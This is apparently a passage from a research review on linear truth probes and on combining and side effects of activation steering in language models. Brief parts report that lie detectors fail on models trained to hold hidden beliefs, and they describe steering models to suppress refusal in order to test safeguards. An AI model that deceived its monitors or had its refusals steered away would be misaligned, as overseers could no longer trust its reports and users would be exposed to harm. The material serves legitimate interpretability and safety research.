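Early probes probably capture whether the city and country match. Poulis and colleagues say they mainly capture the polarity of the sentence, but that can't be quite right, because t_P doesn't separate affirmative from negated statements. In the worked example, its coordinate is 2 for one affirmative and one negated sentence, and −2 for the other two. If early probes do capture the match, the network first works out whether Paris is in France and later applies "not" to the result, as one would expect if it computes the meaning of a whole from its parts. This is an inference from Poulis and colleagues' figures, and they did not test it.

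### More steps, weaker transfer

Probes trained on F0 worked on F1, F2 and F3 in the later layers, but not on F4 or F5. A model can solve F3 by checking two facts, as in F2, although F3 looks like a counting task. The probes began to fail when the list had three cities, and they did only slightly worse with four or five.

Training on a harder task didn't help much. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 itself scored 0.82. The activations therefore distinguished true from false counting statements, but along a different direction. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. Probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Yet at layer 25, probes trained on single operations averaged 0.96 on the factual tasks F0 to F2, so the direction isn't tied to one subject.

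These failures have more than one possible cause. A small model may not have worked out whether a three-step equation is correct by the time it reaches the final full stop, in which case there is no truth value for a probe to read. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions. The harder statements were also longer. F4 is better evidence against a single truth direction because a probe could read the answer there, though that probe may have relied on something specific to the counting task.

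The direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the new directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions were again close to the original ones. The model's position in the exchange seems to matter more than the topic, which fits the finding that good steering vectors come from the point where a model is about to act.

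### Is the difference in the model or in the layer?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blamed the models, not the probes, for the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The number of topics on which the probes generalized rose with the general ability of the model:

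| Model | Topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, both versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

In the stronger models, the kind of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues infer that a consistent truth direction exists only in sufficiently capable models and that simple linear probes are enough to find it. When they replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the probes' scores fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the distinction did not come from the probes.

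They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. They also used only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, and Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong at layer 12. When the two are equally strong, the formula predicts a reading near zero for negated statements, so small differences between topics could decide whether a probe passed. Success on four of six topics is about what one would expect, and the same model might have passed on all six a few layers later.

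Poulis and colleagues also found good transfer from F0 to F1 and F2 in all four of their models, the smallest of which was a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to be large to represent truth consistently under negation. Depth isn't the whole explanation either, because Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of LLaMA 30B and their probes still inverted, though they used a different kind of probe and read the last word instead of the full stop. Most likely, more capable models, including small recent ones, form a general direction that becomes dominant only partway through the network.

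The two groups agree on other logical changes. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements and found that they carried over to statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though less well to "or" on three topics. The probes also carried over to exam and trivia questions. The model's answers to trivia questions were correct 55 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the answers that a probe classified as true, so the probe is useful for filtering answers but weak at detecting false ones. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning such questions require makes transfer harder.

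### The same claim later in a conversation

A conversation changes the context far more than negation does. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked the readings from turn to turn in the chat model Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, supplied the model with each of the two answers in turn, and applied a linear probe to the activation at the answer. They summarized the readings in a margin score:

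margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score in log odds, and the sum runs over all the questions. If the right and wrong answers score 3 and −2 on one question, and 1 and 2 on another, the margin is (3 − (−2)) + (1 − 2) = 4. A negative margin means that the probe scores wrong answers as more factual than right ones on average.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day", so it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and gave it two examples of wrong answers. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99 to 12 per cent, and the margin for the factuality direction turned negative. The direction had evidently tracked which answer was appropriate in the situation. That is normally the true answer, because developers train chat models to be truthful.

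They therefore fitted a new direction on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, and always labelled them by the facts. This excludes any direction that reverses whenever the model has to give wrong answers. They then took two conversations written by other models or people and replayed them as if Gemma had taken part. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

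The new direction still reversed on the topics of both conversations. Its margin for general facts stayed positive, while the margin for questions about consciousness or chakras became negative. The model's own accuracy followed the same pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
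| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The questions about consciousness are a debatable test because the answers counted as correct are based on the assumption that the model has no conscious experience. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its right answers are less ambiguous.

The readings could change quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakra conversation, one exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. Holding the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, rather than replaying a script, gave similar results.

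Text presented as fiction had less effect on the readings. When the user asked for a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the readings hardly changed afterwards. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares its name with the model under test shifted them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. So the model has to have made the false claims in its own voice, and their presence in the context isn't enough.

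Larger models were more susceptible. The reversal also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They also tested one model from another family, Qwen3 14B, but could repeat only the opposite-day experiment with it.

### Steering that reverses

The effect of steering can also change during a conversation. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that predicted, from activations at the token just before the answer, whether the true answer was "yes". Without a preceding conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, adding it made the model more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, it still had roughly its original effect.

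An engineer who tested the vector on single questions and one long conversation could therefore have wrongly concluded that it was safe for the next conversation. The reversal occurred in one of two conversations, which are too few to estimate how common it is.

The direction might keep its meaning even when steering reverses the model's answer. On opposite day, a model that correctly represents the true answer as "yes" should say "no". If the chakra conversation led Gemma to play a character who contradicts the facts, strengthening "the true answer is yes" could likewise produce a "no". This is speculation, but researchers could test it by steering on opposite day, which should cause the same reversal if the explanation is right.

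### Did the concept change, or did the direction measure something else?

Lampinen and colleagues describe the problem as one of construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. An intelligence test that mostly measures vocabulary will look valid until someone gives it to people who are learning the language. Similarly, a factuality direction may look valid until the model plays a character who holds false views.

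At the end of the chakra conversation, the direction classified general facts correctly but claims about chakras wrongly. If it had stopped representing truth and come to represent something else, we would expect it to misclassify the general facts too. It is simpler to suppose that the direction measured the same thing throughout, roughly what the current speaker accepts as true, and that the speaker's view had changed on chakras but not on sound in a vacuum. This also fits the swings in the two-sided argument and Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that the model's representations follow the role it is playing.

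The negation results favour the same interpretation. Even on sentences without "not", the early-layer probes measured whether a city and a country belong together, or something close to it, rather than truth. Researchers noticed this only when a test separated the two.

The best direct evidence comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer questions in the role of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They defined truth by the model's default belief, which is what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and used only questions on which that belief was correct. They then tested whether probes could recognize the correct answer when it appeared under a character's instructions, even though the model would normally give the false answer in that role.

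Another test separated truth from obedience. It asked, for instance, for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The AUROC scores for three of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

| Training data | Character's instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.89 | 0.11 |
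| Answers to "Did you lie?" after an honest or dishonest reply | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on ordinary statements nearly always scored the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the true one, even though its training data included negation. Adding training questions whose true answer violated the instruction fixed this. The perfect score in the last column is expected, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data so that the probe would pass such tests. The score on characters is more informative, because the training data contained none. It suggests that the model keeps a representation of the facts while it plays a character who denies them, and that the older probes failed to detect it.

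This makes Lampinen and colleagues' result harder to explain, because their training data also included questions with instructions to answer wrongly, and their direction reversed anyway. The difference isn't due to the choice of model, since von Klinski and colleagues' probe also scored at least 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B. But von Klinski and colleagues gave the model a one-line description of a character and a single question, and they leave long conversations to later work. They also included negated statements and read the activation at the end of the reply instead of at "Yes" or "No". Running their probe on the chakra conversation would show whether the model still represents the facts there. If the probe failed too, it would be much more plausible that long conversations change the representation itself.

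For an activation pattern to count as a representation, Millière and Buckner require that it carry information and that the model use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann also require that the pattern can be wrong, which is hard to test by probing alone. When the probe classifies a false claim about chakras as true, either the model represents the claim wrongly or the probe misreads the model. The probe's output is the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence, such as interventions, to tell them apart.

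A general truth direction can exist even when a probe trained on one kind of truth fails on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, and probes for sycophancy failed to detect factual truth, but training on all the kinds of truth together produced one direction that worked for all of them. Models probably contain several directions, ranging from narrow to general, that classify simple statements the same way, so a probe trained only on simple statements may find any of them.

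Even the best of these probes may fail on a model that has learned to deceive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and the detectors did better on more capable models. Every activation-based detector did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

Which direction an engineer should use depends on the purpose. A monitor that protects users from falsehoods should use the direction that tracks the model's default belief, while one that detects when a model has adopted a strange role might work better with the direction that tracks the speaker's current view. Confusing the two matters more in steering. If a vector labelled "truth" strengthens whatever the current character accepts, adding it during the chakra conversation could make the model more confident that it is a god.

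## What happens when several steering vectors are added together?

A developer who wants an assistant to be more honest and less flattering may have to add two steering vectors at once. The second vector changes the activations, much as a new prompt or a long conversation does, so the first may work differently than it does alone.

### Joint success and interaction

To find out whether two vectors, A and B, affect each other, researchers need to score the same behaviour on the same prompts in four conditions: without steering, with A, with B, and with both. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects:

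interaction = y(A and B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither)

Here y is the average score in each condition. Suppose honesty averages 4 out of 10 without steering, 7 with an honesty vector and 3 with a vector against flattery. The separate effects are +3 and −1, so if they simply add, the score with both vectors will be 6. The interaction is zero if the model scores 6 and −2 if it scores 4.

In this example, the vector against flattery harms honesty even when the interaction is zero. Overlapping directions can cause that kind of harm in a linear network, and testing each vector alone would reveal it. An interaction can arise only from a nonlinear step between the steering and the score, and detecting it requires testing the vectors together.

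The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, a vector that adds 2 to the log odds raises a probability from 50 to 88 per cent, and two such vectors together raise it to 98 per cent. The interaction is zero in log odds but 98 − 88 − 88 + 50 = −28 in percentage points, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent.

Many studies count the answers that satisfy both constraints, and the natural baseline for that joint rate is the product of the two individual rates. If 90 per cent of answers satisfy one constraint and 80 per cent satisfy the other, 72 per cent should satisfy both if the two are independent. A joint rate of 72 per cent may therefore look like a failure of composition even though neither intervention has weakened the other.

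Most published work on combining steering vectors reports only whether the combination worked. Comparing the combined effect with the separate effects is more common in other research. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, asked the models in plain words to give more or less weight to each of two qualities, in all four combinations. The typical interaction, or departure from the sum of the separate effects, was about a third the size of the typical separate effect. Ordinary instructions don't combine additively either, so it would be unreasonable to expect vectors to do so perfectly.

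### A direct measurement

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured interactions among many directions at once. They used sparse autoencoders to split an activation into concept directions, took the 16 strongest for each prompt, and deleted random subsets. After each deletion they recorded the model's behaviour, such as its preference for the correct verb. They then fitted an equation that gave each direction one fixed effect, and tested it on subsets left out of the fit. If the effects add perfectly, the share of the variation that the equation fails to explain is zero.

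The share was small for many tasks. In Mistral 7B, it was about 0.02 for subject-verb agreement, and it rose to 0.12 when Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 directions with random mixtures of them that spanned the same space. The autoencoder's directions did better than such mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task, which is some evidence that they correspond to parts the network processes separately.

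Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B and tested 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 exam questions. Adding up the directions' individual effects left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained. Allowing each pair of directions its own extra effect reduced this to 39 per cent. Part of the remainder is estimation error, because the larger equation estimates 120 pair effects from about 500 combinations. Even so, testing the 16 directions one at a time would have been a poor way to predict their joint effects.

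The two experiments differ in more than one way, so the contrast is only suggestive. A likely explanation is that deleting a few directions leaves an activation fairly close to one the model produces on its own, while adding as many as 16 directions can produce an activation unlike any the later layers have processed before.

In eight of nine comparisons, deletions also combined more additively in later layers, partly because fewer nonlinear steps remained. Engineers can't easily use this, since steering often works poorly near the end of the network.

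### One merged vector or several layers

The first systematic attempt to combine steering vectors had discouraging results. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) built CAA vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. Four worked when applied individually, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

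They merged the five vectors into one in eight ways, by summing or averaging them, with or without weighting each by the strength that had worked best for it individually, and then adding or subtracting the result. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction, and even there one of the subtractions increased it. Opposition to immigration generally fell when they added the merged vector and rose when they subtracted it.

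Averaging explains some of these failures. The average of five vectors contains each at a fifth of its strength, so its effect should be smaller even if the vectors don't interact. The reversals are harder to explain, though overlap between the vectors could produce them even in a linear network. Van der Weij and colleagues compared joint effects with separate ones, but they didn't measure how each vector alone affected the other four behaviours, so their results can't separate overlap from interaction.

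They also injected the five vectors at five neighbouring layers, 11 to 15. Steering worked about as well as it had with single vectors for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking, but its effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were weak and erratic. They had expected interactions between the layers to spoil the result, but concluded that these interactions were less of a problem than merging the vectors.

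Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, followed this advice and gave each vector its own layer. In the small model Phi-3, they combined a format instruction with a length limit, and a lowercase instruction with a ban on a particular word. The model got better at following both instructions in each pair. A vector built from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely, so for the ban they subtracted a vector built for including the word.

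Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, combined a vector for a language with one for informality or unsafe content in Mistral 7B. They added the vectors to the output of every attention head in every layer, and at each step they set each vector's strength by how much strong steering would change the next token. The strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens, because a reply that has begun in Italian tends to continue in Italian. The resulting text showed both properties and remained fluent. Steering at a constant strength also worked fairly well, but the right strength differed between properties. Neither this study nor the one on Phi-3 calculated an interaction.

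### Language, brevity and refusal in four models

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that plain addition had failed because researchers had chosen the wrong layers and strengths. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. They built difference-in-means vectors for answering in each of nine non-English languages, for answering briefly, and for a behaviour related to refusal, and scaled every vector to length 1.

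They first steered with one vector at a time, at four layers and five strengths. Language steering generally worked best at the earliest of the four layers and failed almost completely at the latest. The other two vectors worked best at the second layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for instance, this meant layer 6 for language and layer 14 for brevity. Kang and colleagues then kept these settings and ran the vectors together, with plain instructions as the comparison:

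| Combination | Steering compared with instructions |
|---|---|
| Language and refusal-related vector | Better on average in all four models |
| Language and brevity | Generally worse, and less consistent across languages |
| All three | Better in all four models, but variable across languages |

Steering did worse than instructions when it combined only language and brevity, but better when it combined three vectors. The three vectors likely did better because the models often refused in spite of instructions, which made instructions a weak comparison wherever refusal was involved. Language with brevity is therefore the fairer test of composition.

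The scoring also leaves some doubt about the successes. Kang and colleagues averaged each measure over all the answers and then took the harmonic mean of the averages. A model that gave long German answers to half the prompts and very short English answers to the other half could get a respectable score without ever giving a short German answer. Checking whether each answer was both short and in German would rule this out.

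Kang and colleagues also measured the angles between their vectors. The three kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular to one another, but the language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly in late layers, more so for languages that need more tokens per sentence. The researchers conjecture that vectors may have to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. In the larger Qwen model, adding the refusal-related vector weakened language steering only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers.

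The evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the overlaps are in late layers, where neither vector was injected. The paper calls this evidence preliminary and reports no interaction term.

### Summed vectors, instructions and learned tokens

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. An answer succeeded only if it satisfied every constraint in a combination. They built the combinations from 15 constraints that a program can check, such as answering in French, in 50 to 70 words, in capitals or in a given number of sentences, and tested each combination on 1,000 prompts.

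Their own method trains a new input token for each constraint and adds nothing to the activations in the middle of the network. They trained each token so that placing it after the prompt would give the same probabilities as giving the model a written instruction. They then trained another token, "and", to stand between two constraint tokens. They kept the model's weights and the constraint tokens fixed during this stage, so only "and" could learn how to join the constraints. They left four constraints out of this stage: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences.

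The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that satisfied all the constraints. "New" combinations contain at least one of the four left out of the training of "and":

| Method | Familiar pairs | New pairs | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA vectors, summed | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Constraint tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Constraint tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 47.1 |
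| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Constraint tokens with the trained "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 62.9 |

New pairs are harder for every method, including those that don't train an "and". For example, German and title case are awkward to combine because German has its own capitalization rules.

On single constraints, written instructions succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time for those used to train "and" and 81.6 per cent for the four left out. If success on each constraint were independent, the instructions would have a success rate of about 77 per cent on new pairs with one left-out constraint and 67 per cent on pairs with two. The observed rate, 71.8 per cent, lies between these. The same calculation for the trained tokens gives 79 and 69 per cent, and the observed rate of 76.9 per cent again lies between them. So both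 methods seem to lose little accuracy when constraints are combined, and most of their failures on pairs probably come from difficulty with a single constraint.

### Did the single vectors work?

The same calculation can't be done for CAA, because Radevski and colleagues don't report how often its vectors satisfied a single constraint. Its 0.5 per cent success rate for pairs is what we would expect if each vector succeeded independently about 7 per cent of the time. In that case, the method was already failing with single vectors.

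When Stolfo and colleagues steered with single format and language vectors and gave no written instruction, success rose only from about 10 to about 30 per cent. If two vectors each succeeded 30 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would succeed together 9 per cent of the time. Stolfo and colleagues also thought it impractical to build a vector for every possible length, so they used a general vector for brevity. A difference in means may not contain an instruction as exact as "70 to 90 words".

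A language model acting as judge rated the text quality of the CAA answers 1.1 out of 5, barely above the minimum, and Radevski and colleagues describe the output as broken. They added every vector at layer 10 with a multiplier of 3, which they had chosen on single constraints in a small validation set. The sum may have been too strong, but one vector at that strength might already have ruined the text, in which case the result isn't evidence about adding vectors. Running each vector alone, and then the pair at half strength, would have shown which explanation was right.

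The 0.5 per cent figure is therefore a good reason not to use CAA in this way for exact constraints, but it is weak evidence about whether steering vectors compose.

### Why do the results differ?

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) combined nine languages with seven behaviours, each steered in both directions, and tested the resulting 126 pairs on nine models. Constant vectors added at every layer scored 49.6 out of 100 on the harmonic mean of language, behaviour and relevance scores, compared with 72.4 for prompting.

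Cancellation between the vectors doesn't explain the low score. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two pushes together were 0.74 times as long as the sum of their separate lengths. Perpendicular pushes of equal length would give 0.71, and opposite ones would give zero. This result suggests that being nearly perpendicular isn't enough for vectors to combine well, though Kang and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, may be right that it is necessary.

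Results from Gurgurov and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of the interaction between vectors. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7 per cent without steering, 62.3 with one constant vector and 41.6 with two. If the losses simply added, the average with two vectors would be about 54 per cent. The interaction is the extra loss of about 12 points. This estimate is rough because it compares averages over many vectors.

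The studies of constant addition differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Where the vectors went | Joint result | Interaction calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Weij and colleagues | One layer, merged | Mostly failed | No, but compared with single effects |
| van der Weij and colleagues | Five neighbouring layers | Two of five behaviours reliable | No, but compared with single effects |
| Stolfo and colleagues | A layer for each vector | Both constraints improved | No |
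| Scalena and colleagues | Every attention head | Both properties present | No |
| Kang and colleagues | Early layer for language, middle layer for the rest | Depended on the pair | No |
| Radevski and colleagues | Layer 10 for all | Almost never succeeded | No |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Every layer | Well below prompting | No, but the knowledge scores allow an estimate |

Using separate layers seems to help, but it can't fully explain why some combinations work. A vector added to the residual stream stays there, so after the last injection the stream contains both vectors. In Kang and colleagues' combination of three vectors, the brevity and refusal-related vectors shared a layer, and Scalena and colleagues succeeded while steering at every layer. Separate layers may help mainly because researchers who use them also look for the best place for each vector.

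Strength probably matters more. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.4 times as long as either, and the sum of five is 2.2 times as long, so strengths that are safe alone can be too much together. The vectors may also differ in length. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest of a set of personality vectors could be 2.8 times as long as the shortest, and that which one was longest changed from layer to layer. Among vectors for tone, "concise" and "expert" partly opposed each other (cosine −0.45), while "casual" and "empathetic" overlapped (cosine 0.46). If two vectors had a cosine of −0.45 and one were 2.8 times as long as the other, their sum would point slightly away from the shorter one, since 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26.

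Success also depends on which behaviours are combined. Most of the successes combine a language with something else. A language is unusually easy to combine because it affects nearly every word without changing the content, and the first few words of a reply largely determine the language of the rest. Two dispositions, such as honesty and agreeableness, conflict because both affect what the reply says. The least successful combinations involved such dispositions or exact limits on a reply's form.

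Finally, some scores are stricter than others. If half of the answers satisfy each of two constraints, independently of the other, only a quarter satisfy both, but the harmonic mean of the two rates is still one half. Radevski and colleagues used the stricter kind of score and Kang and colleagues used the more lenient kind, so comparing their numbers directly would exaggerate the disagreement.

### Gates that adjust each vector's strength

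Several methods keep the sum but let the strength of each vector depend on the activation:

h' = h + g₁(h)v₁ + g₂(h)v₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are gates, small functions that take the current activation and return a strength. Ordinary steering is the special case where both are constant. With gates, an honesty vector can be strong at tokens where the model is about to generate misleading text and close to zero elsewhere, so it interferes less with other vectors.

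*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAT-Steer, which learns the steering vectors and a gate for each one. Training pushes the vectors towards being nearly perpendicular and the gates towards staying closed at most tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found that the improvement came from choosing the right tokens, not just from steering fewer of them, and that the method's advantage over other methods grew with the number of behaviours.

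*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) lists MAT-Steer's gains on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias as 8.5 to 12 percentage points, and reports gains of about 10 points from simpler methods on a different model. Gurgurov and colleagues could not get MAT-Steer to work well in their tests, where the second behaviour often hardly responded. They caution that this doesn't show the method is ineffective in general.

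They used a simpler gate, in which each vector stays fixed and its strength at each layer is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. When they trained each gate alone and then ran two together, the average score over the 126 pairs was 64.8. When they trained the two gates together, on texts that showed both properties, the average rose to 82.5, ten points above prompting. When they trained only the second gate, with the first one running, the average was 78.3.

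The vectors were the same in all three versions, so their directions can't have been the main obstacle. Training a gate alone never exposes it to activations that another vector has already altered. Joint training corrects this, though some of the improvement may come from training on the exact combination used in the test.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the jointly trained gates tended to act more strongly together than the separately trained ones, but they had the same sign in only 39 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for the separately trained gates. More than half the time, one vector was pushing towards its property while the other was pushing away from its own. Adding a steady amount of each vector evidently wasn't the best way to get both properties.

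Other methods change the direction as well as the strength. K-Steering trains a nonlinear classifier to recognize all the target behaviours from an activation, then moves the activation in the direction that most improves the classifier's scores at that point. ORBIT, from Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates the activation within the space that the steering vectors span, which keeps its length the same, and skips tokens whose activations already point the right way. In their own tests on tones and personality traits, ORBIT did better than both K-Steering and summed CAA vectors. On Gurgurov and colleagues' pairs, however, ORBIT scored 48.2 and K-Steering 43.2, so neither beat constant addition, which scored 49.6.

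### Does composition need more than addition?

The experiment with the trained "and" shows that two parts that work separately may need something else to make them work together. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, success on new pairs was 49.7 per cent without "and" and 69.1 per cent with it. This result doesn't rule out that networks compose by adding, because the experiment never added the constraint tokens together. Each token had its own position in the input, and the model combined them through attention, as it combines words.

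Radevski and colleagues believe that the token learned composition itself. It works with constraints that were not in its training data, and with three constraints at once even though it was trained only on pairs. It is also far from every word in the model's vocabulary, including "and", though this is partly because they trained it to be perpendicular to the constraint tokens.

A more modest explanation is that each constraint token always appeared alone in training, and the "and" token prepares the model for a second one. The same mismatch between training and use hurt the separately trained gates. But the gates need new training for every pair, while a single "and" token works for many pairs, so it must have learned something general.

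It still falls short of the operation that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. A classical machine that can join any two expressions can join the result to a third and a fourth. With Qwen3-14B, the trained tokens' success rate fell from 76.3 to 53.5 per cent when a fourth constraint was added to three, while the rate for written instructions fell only from 70.6 to 64.4 per cent. With four constraints, success also depended on the order of the tokens, and the best and worst orders differed by 60 percentage points on average. Steering vectors added at one layer avoid this problem because their sum is the same in any order.

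*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) proposes testing addition by building a vector directly for two targets together, then checking whether it is a combination of the two single vectors. For honesty and flattery, an engineer could contrast honest, unflattering answers with dishonest, flattering ones. If the resulting vector lay close to the plane of the two single vectors, adjusting their strengths might be enough to make their sum work. If it worked well but lay mostly outside that plane, no choice of constant strengths would reproduce it.

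## Does steering one safety property change others?

Even a vector that greatly reduced an assistant's flattery would be a bad choice if it also made the assistant comply with harmful requests more often. Researchers call such unintended changes in other behaviours entanglement. Ong and colleagues found significant entanglement in a third to a half of the pairs of behaviours they tested. An engineer's options for dealing with a side effect depend on its cause.

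### Three causes of a side effect

Steering one safety property can change another because their directions overlap, even if the concepts are unrelated. A steering vector can also encode irrelevant features of its training examples. A vector that better isolates the intended property should reduce both problems.

A cleaner vector won't prevent side effects if the concepts are related in the world. People who become less warm tend to flatter less and criticize more harshly, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned this. Steering it to be less warm would then reduce flattery and increase harshness, even with a perfect warmth vector.

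A side effect can also come from general damage to the model. Strong enough steering in any direction can move activations outside the range that later layers handle well. The model then gets worse at many things, possibly including refusing harmful requests.

Comparisons can partly separate these causes. Suppose steering against flattery raises compliance with harmful requests from 5 to 15 per cent, and random vectors of the same length raise it to 12 per cent on average. Then only 3 of the 10 percentage points come from the vector's direction. If that 3-point effect disappears when the engineer builds the vector another way or uses another model, accidental overlap is the likely cause. If it persists, and instructing the model to flatter less has the same side effect, the concepts are probably related.

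### Measuring entanglement

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered models towards one safety goal at a time and measured what happened to the others. Their benchmark has 18 datasets in nine groups, which they call perspectives. Four of these are two kinds of bias (agreeing with toxic statements and relying on stereotypes) and two kinds of hallucination (misreporting a supplied text and inventing facts). The other five are:

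- refusal of harmful requests
- reasoning
- social behaviours, such as sycophancy, favouring one company's products, claiming human traits and trying to keep users talking
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and whether the model quietly alters an opinion that a user asks it to rephrase
- normative judgment, which covers moral dilemmas and political opinions

They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods: CAA, DIM, ACE, PCA and LAT. DIM and ACE both ablate a difference-in-means direction. DIM removes the component along that direction, while ACE sets it to its average on examples without the behaviour, which avoids the overshooting of plain ablation. PCA adds a direction along which activations vary most, and LAT adds one along which the differences between random pairs of activations vary most.

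Siu and colleagues used each method to try to reduce each kind of bias and hallucination. They also suppressed refusal to test how robust the models' safeguards are. In their standard setting, they discarded interventions that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, which should exclude the worst general damage.

They scored the results with two formulas, where y is a dataset's score before steering and y' its score afterwards:

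effectiveness = mean of (y' − y) / (1 − y), over the target's datasets

entanglement = √(mean of (y' − y)²), over all the other datasets

If steering raises the target score from 0.60 to 0.80, it closes half of the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 0.5. Suppose the score on one of four other datasets falls by 0.20 and the other three scores stay the same. The entanglement is then √(0.04/4) = 0.10. If all four scores had changed by 0.05, the average change would be the same size, but the entanglement would be 0.05. The formula therefore gives extra weight to large changes. It also counts improvements as entanglement, because squaring removes the sign.

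### What changed and what didn't

The table gives the entanglement in percentage points, combined across models and methods. It leaves out political opinions, where neither direction counts as harm.

| Measured behaviour | Refusal suppressed | Steered against hallucination | Steered against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
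| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reasoning hardly changed, so general damage to the model can't be the main explanation for the larger changes. Individual results were often much worse than these averages. Social behaviours degraded by up to 76 per cent, and suppressing refusal lowered performance on moral dilemmas by up to 26 per cent.

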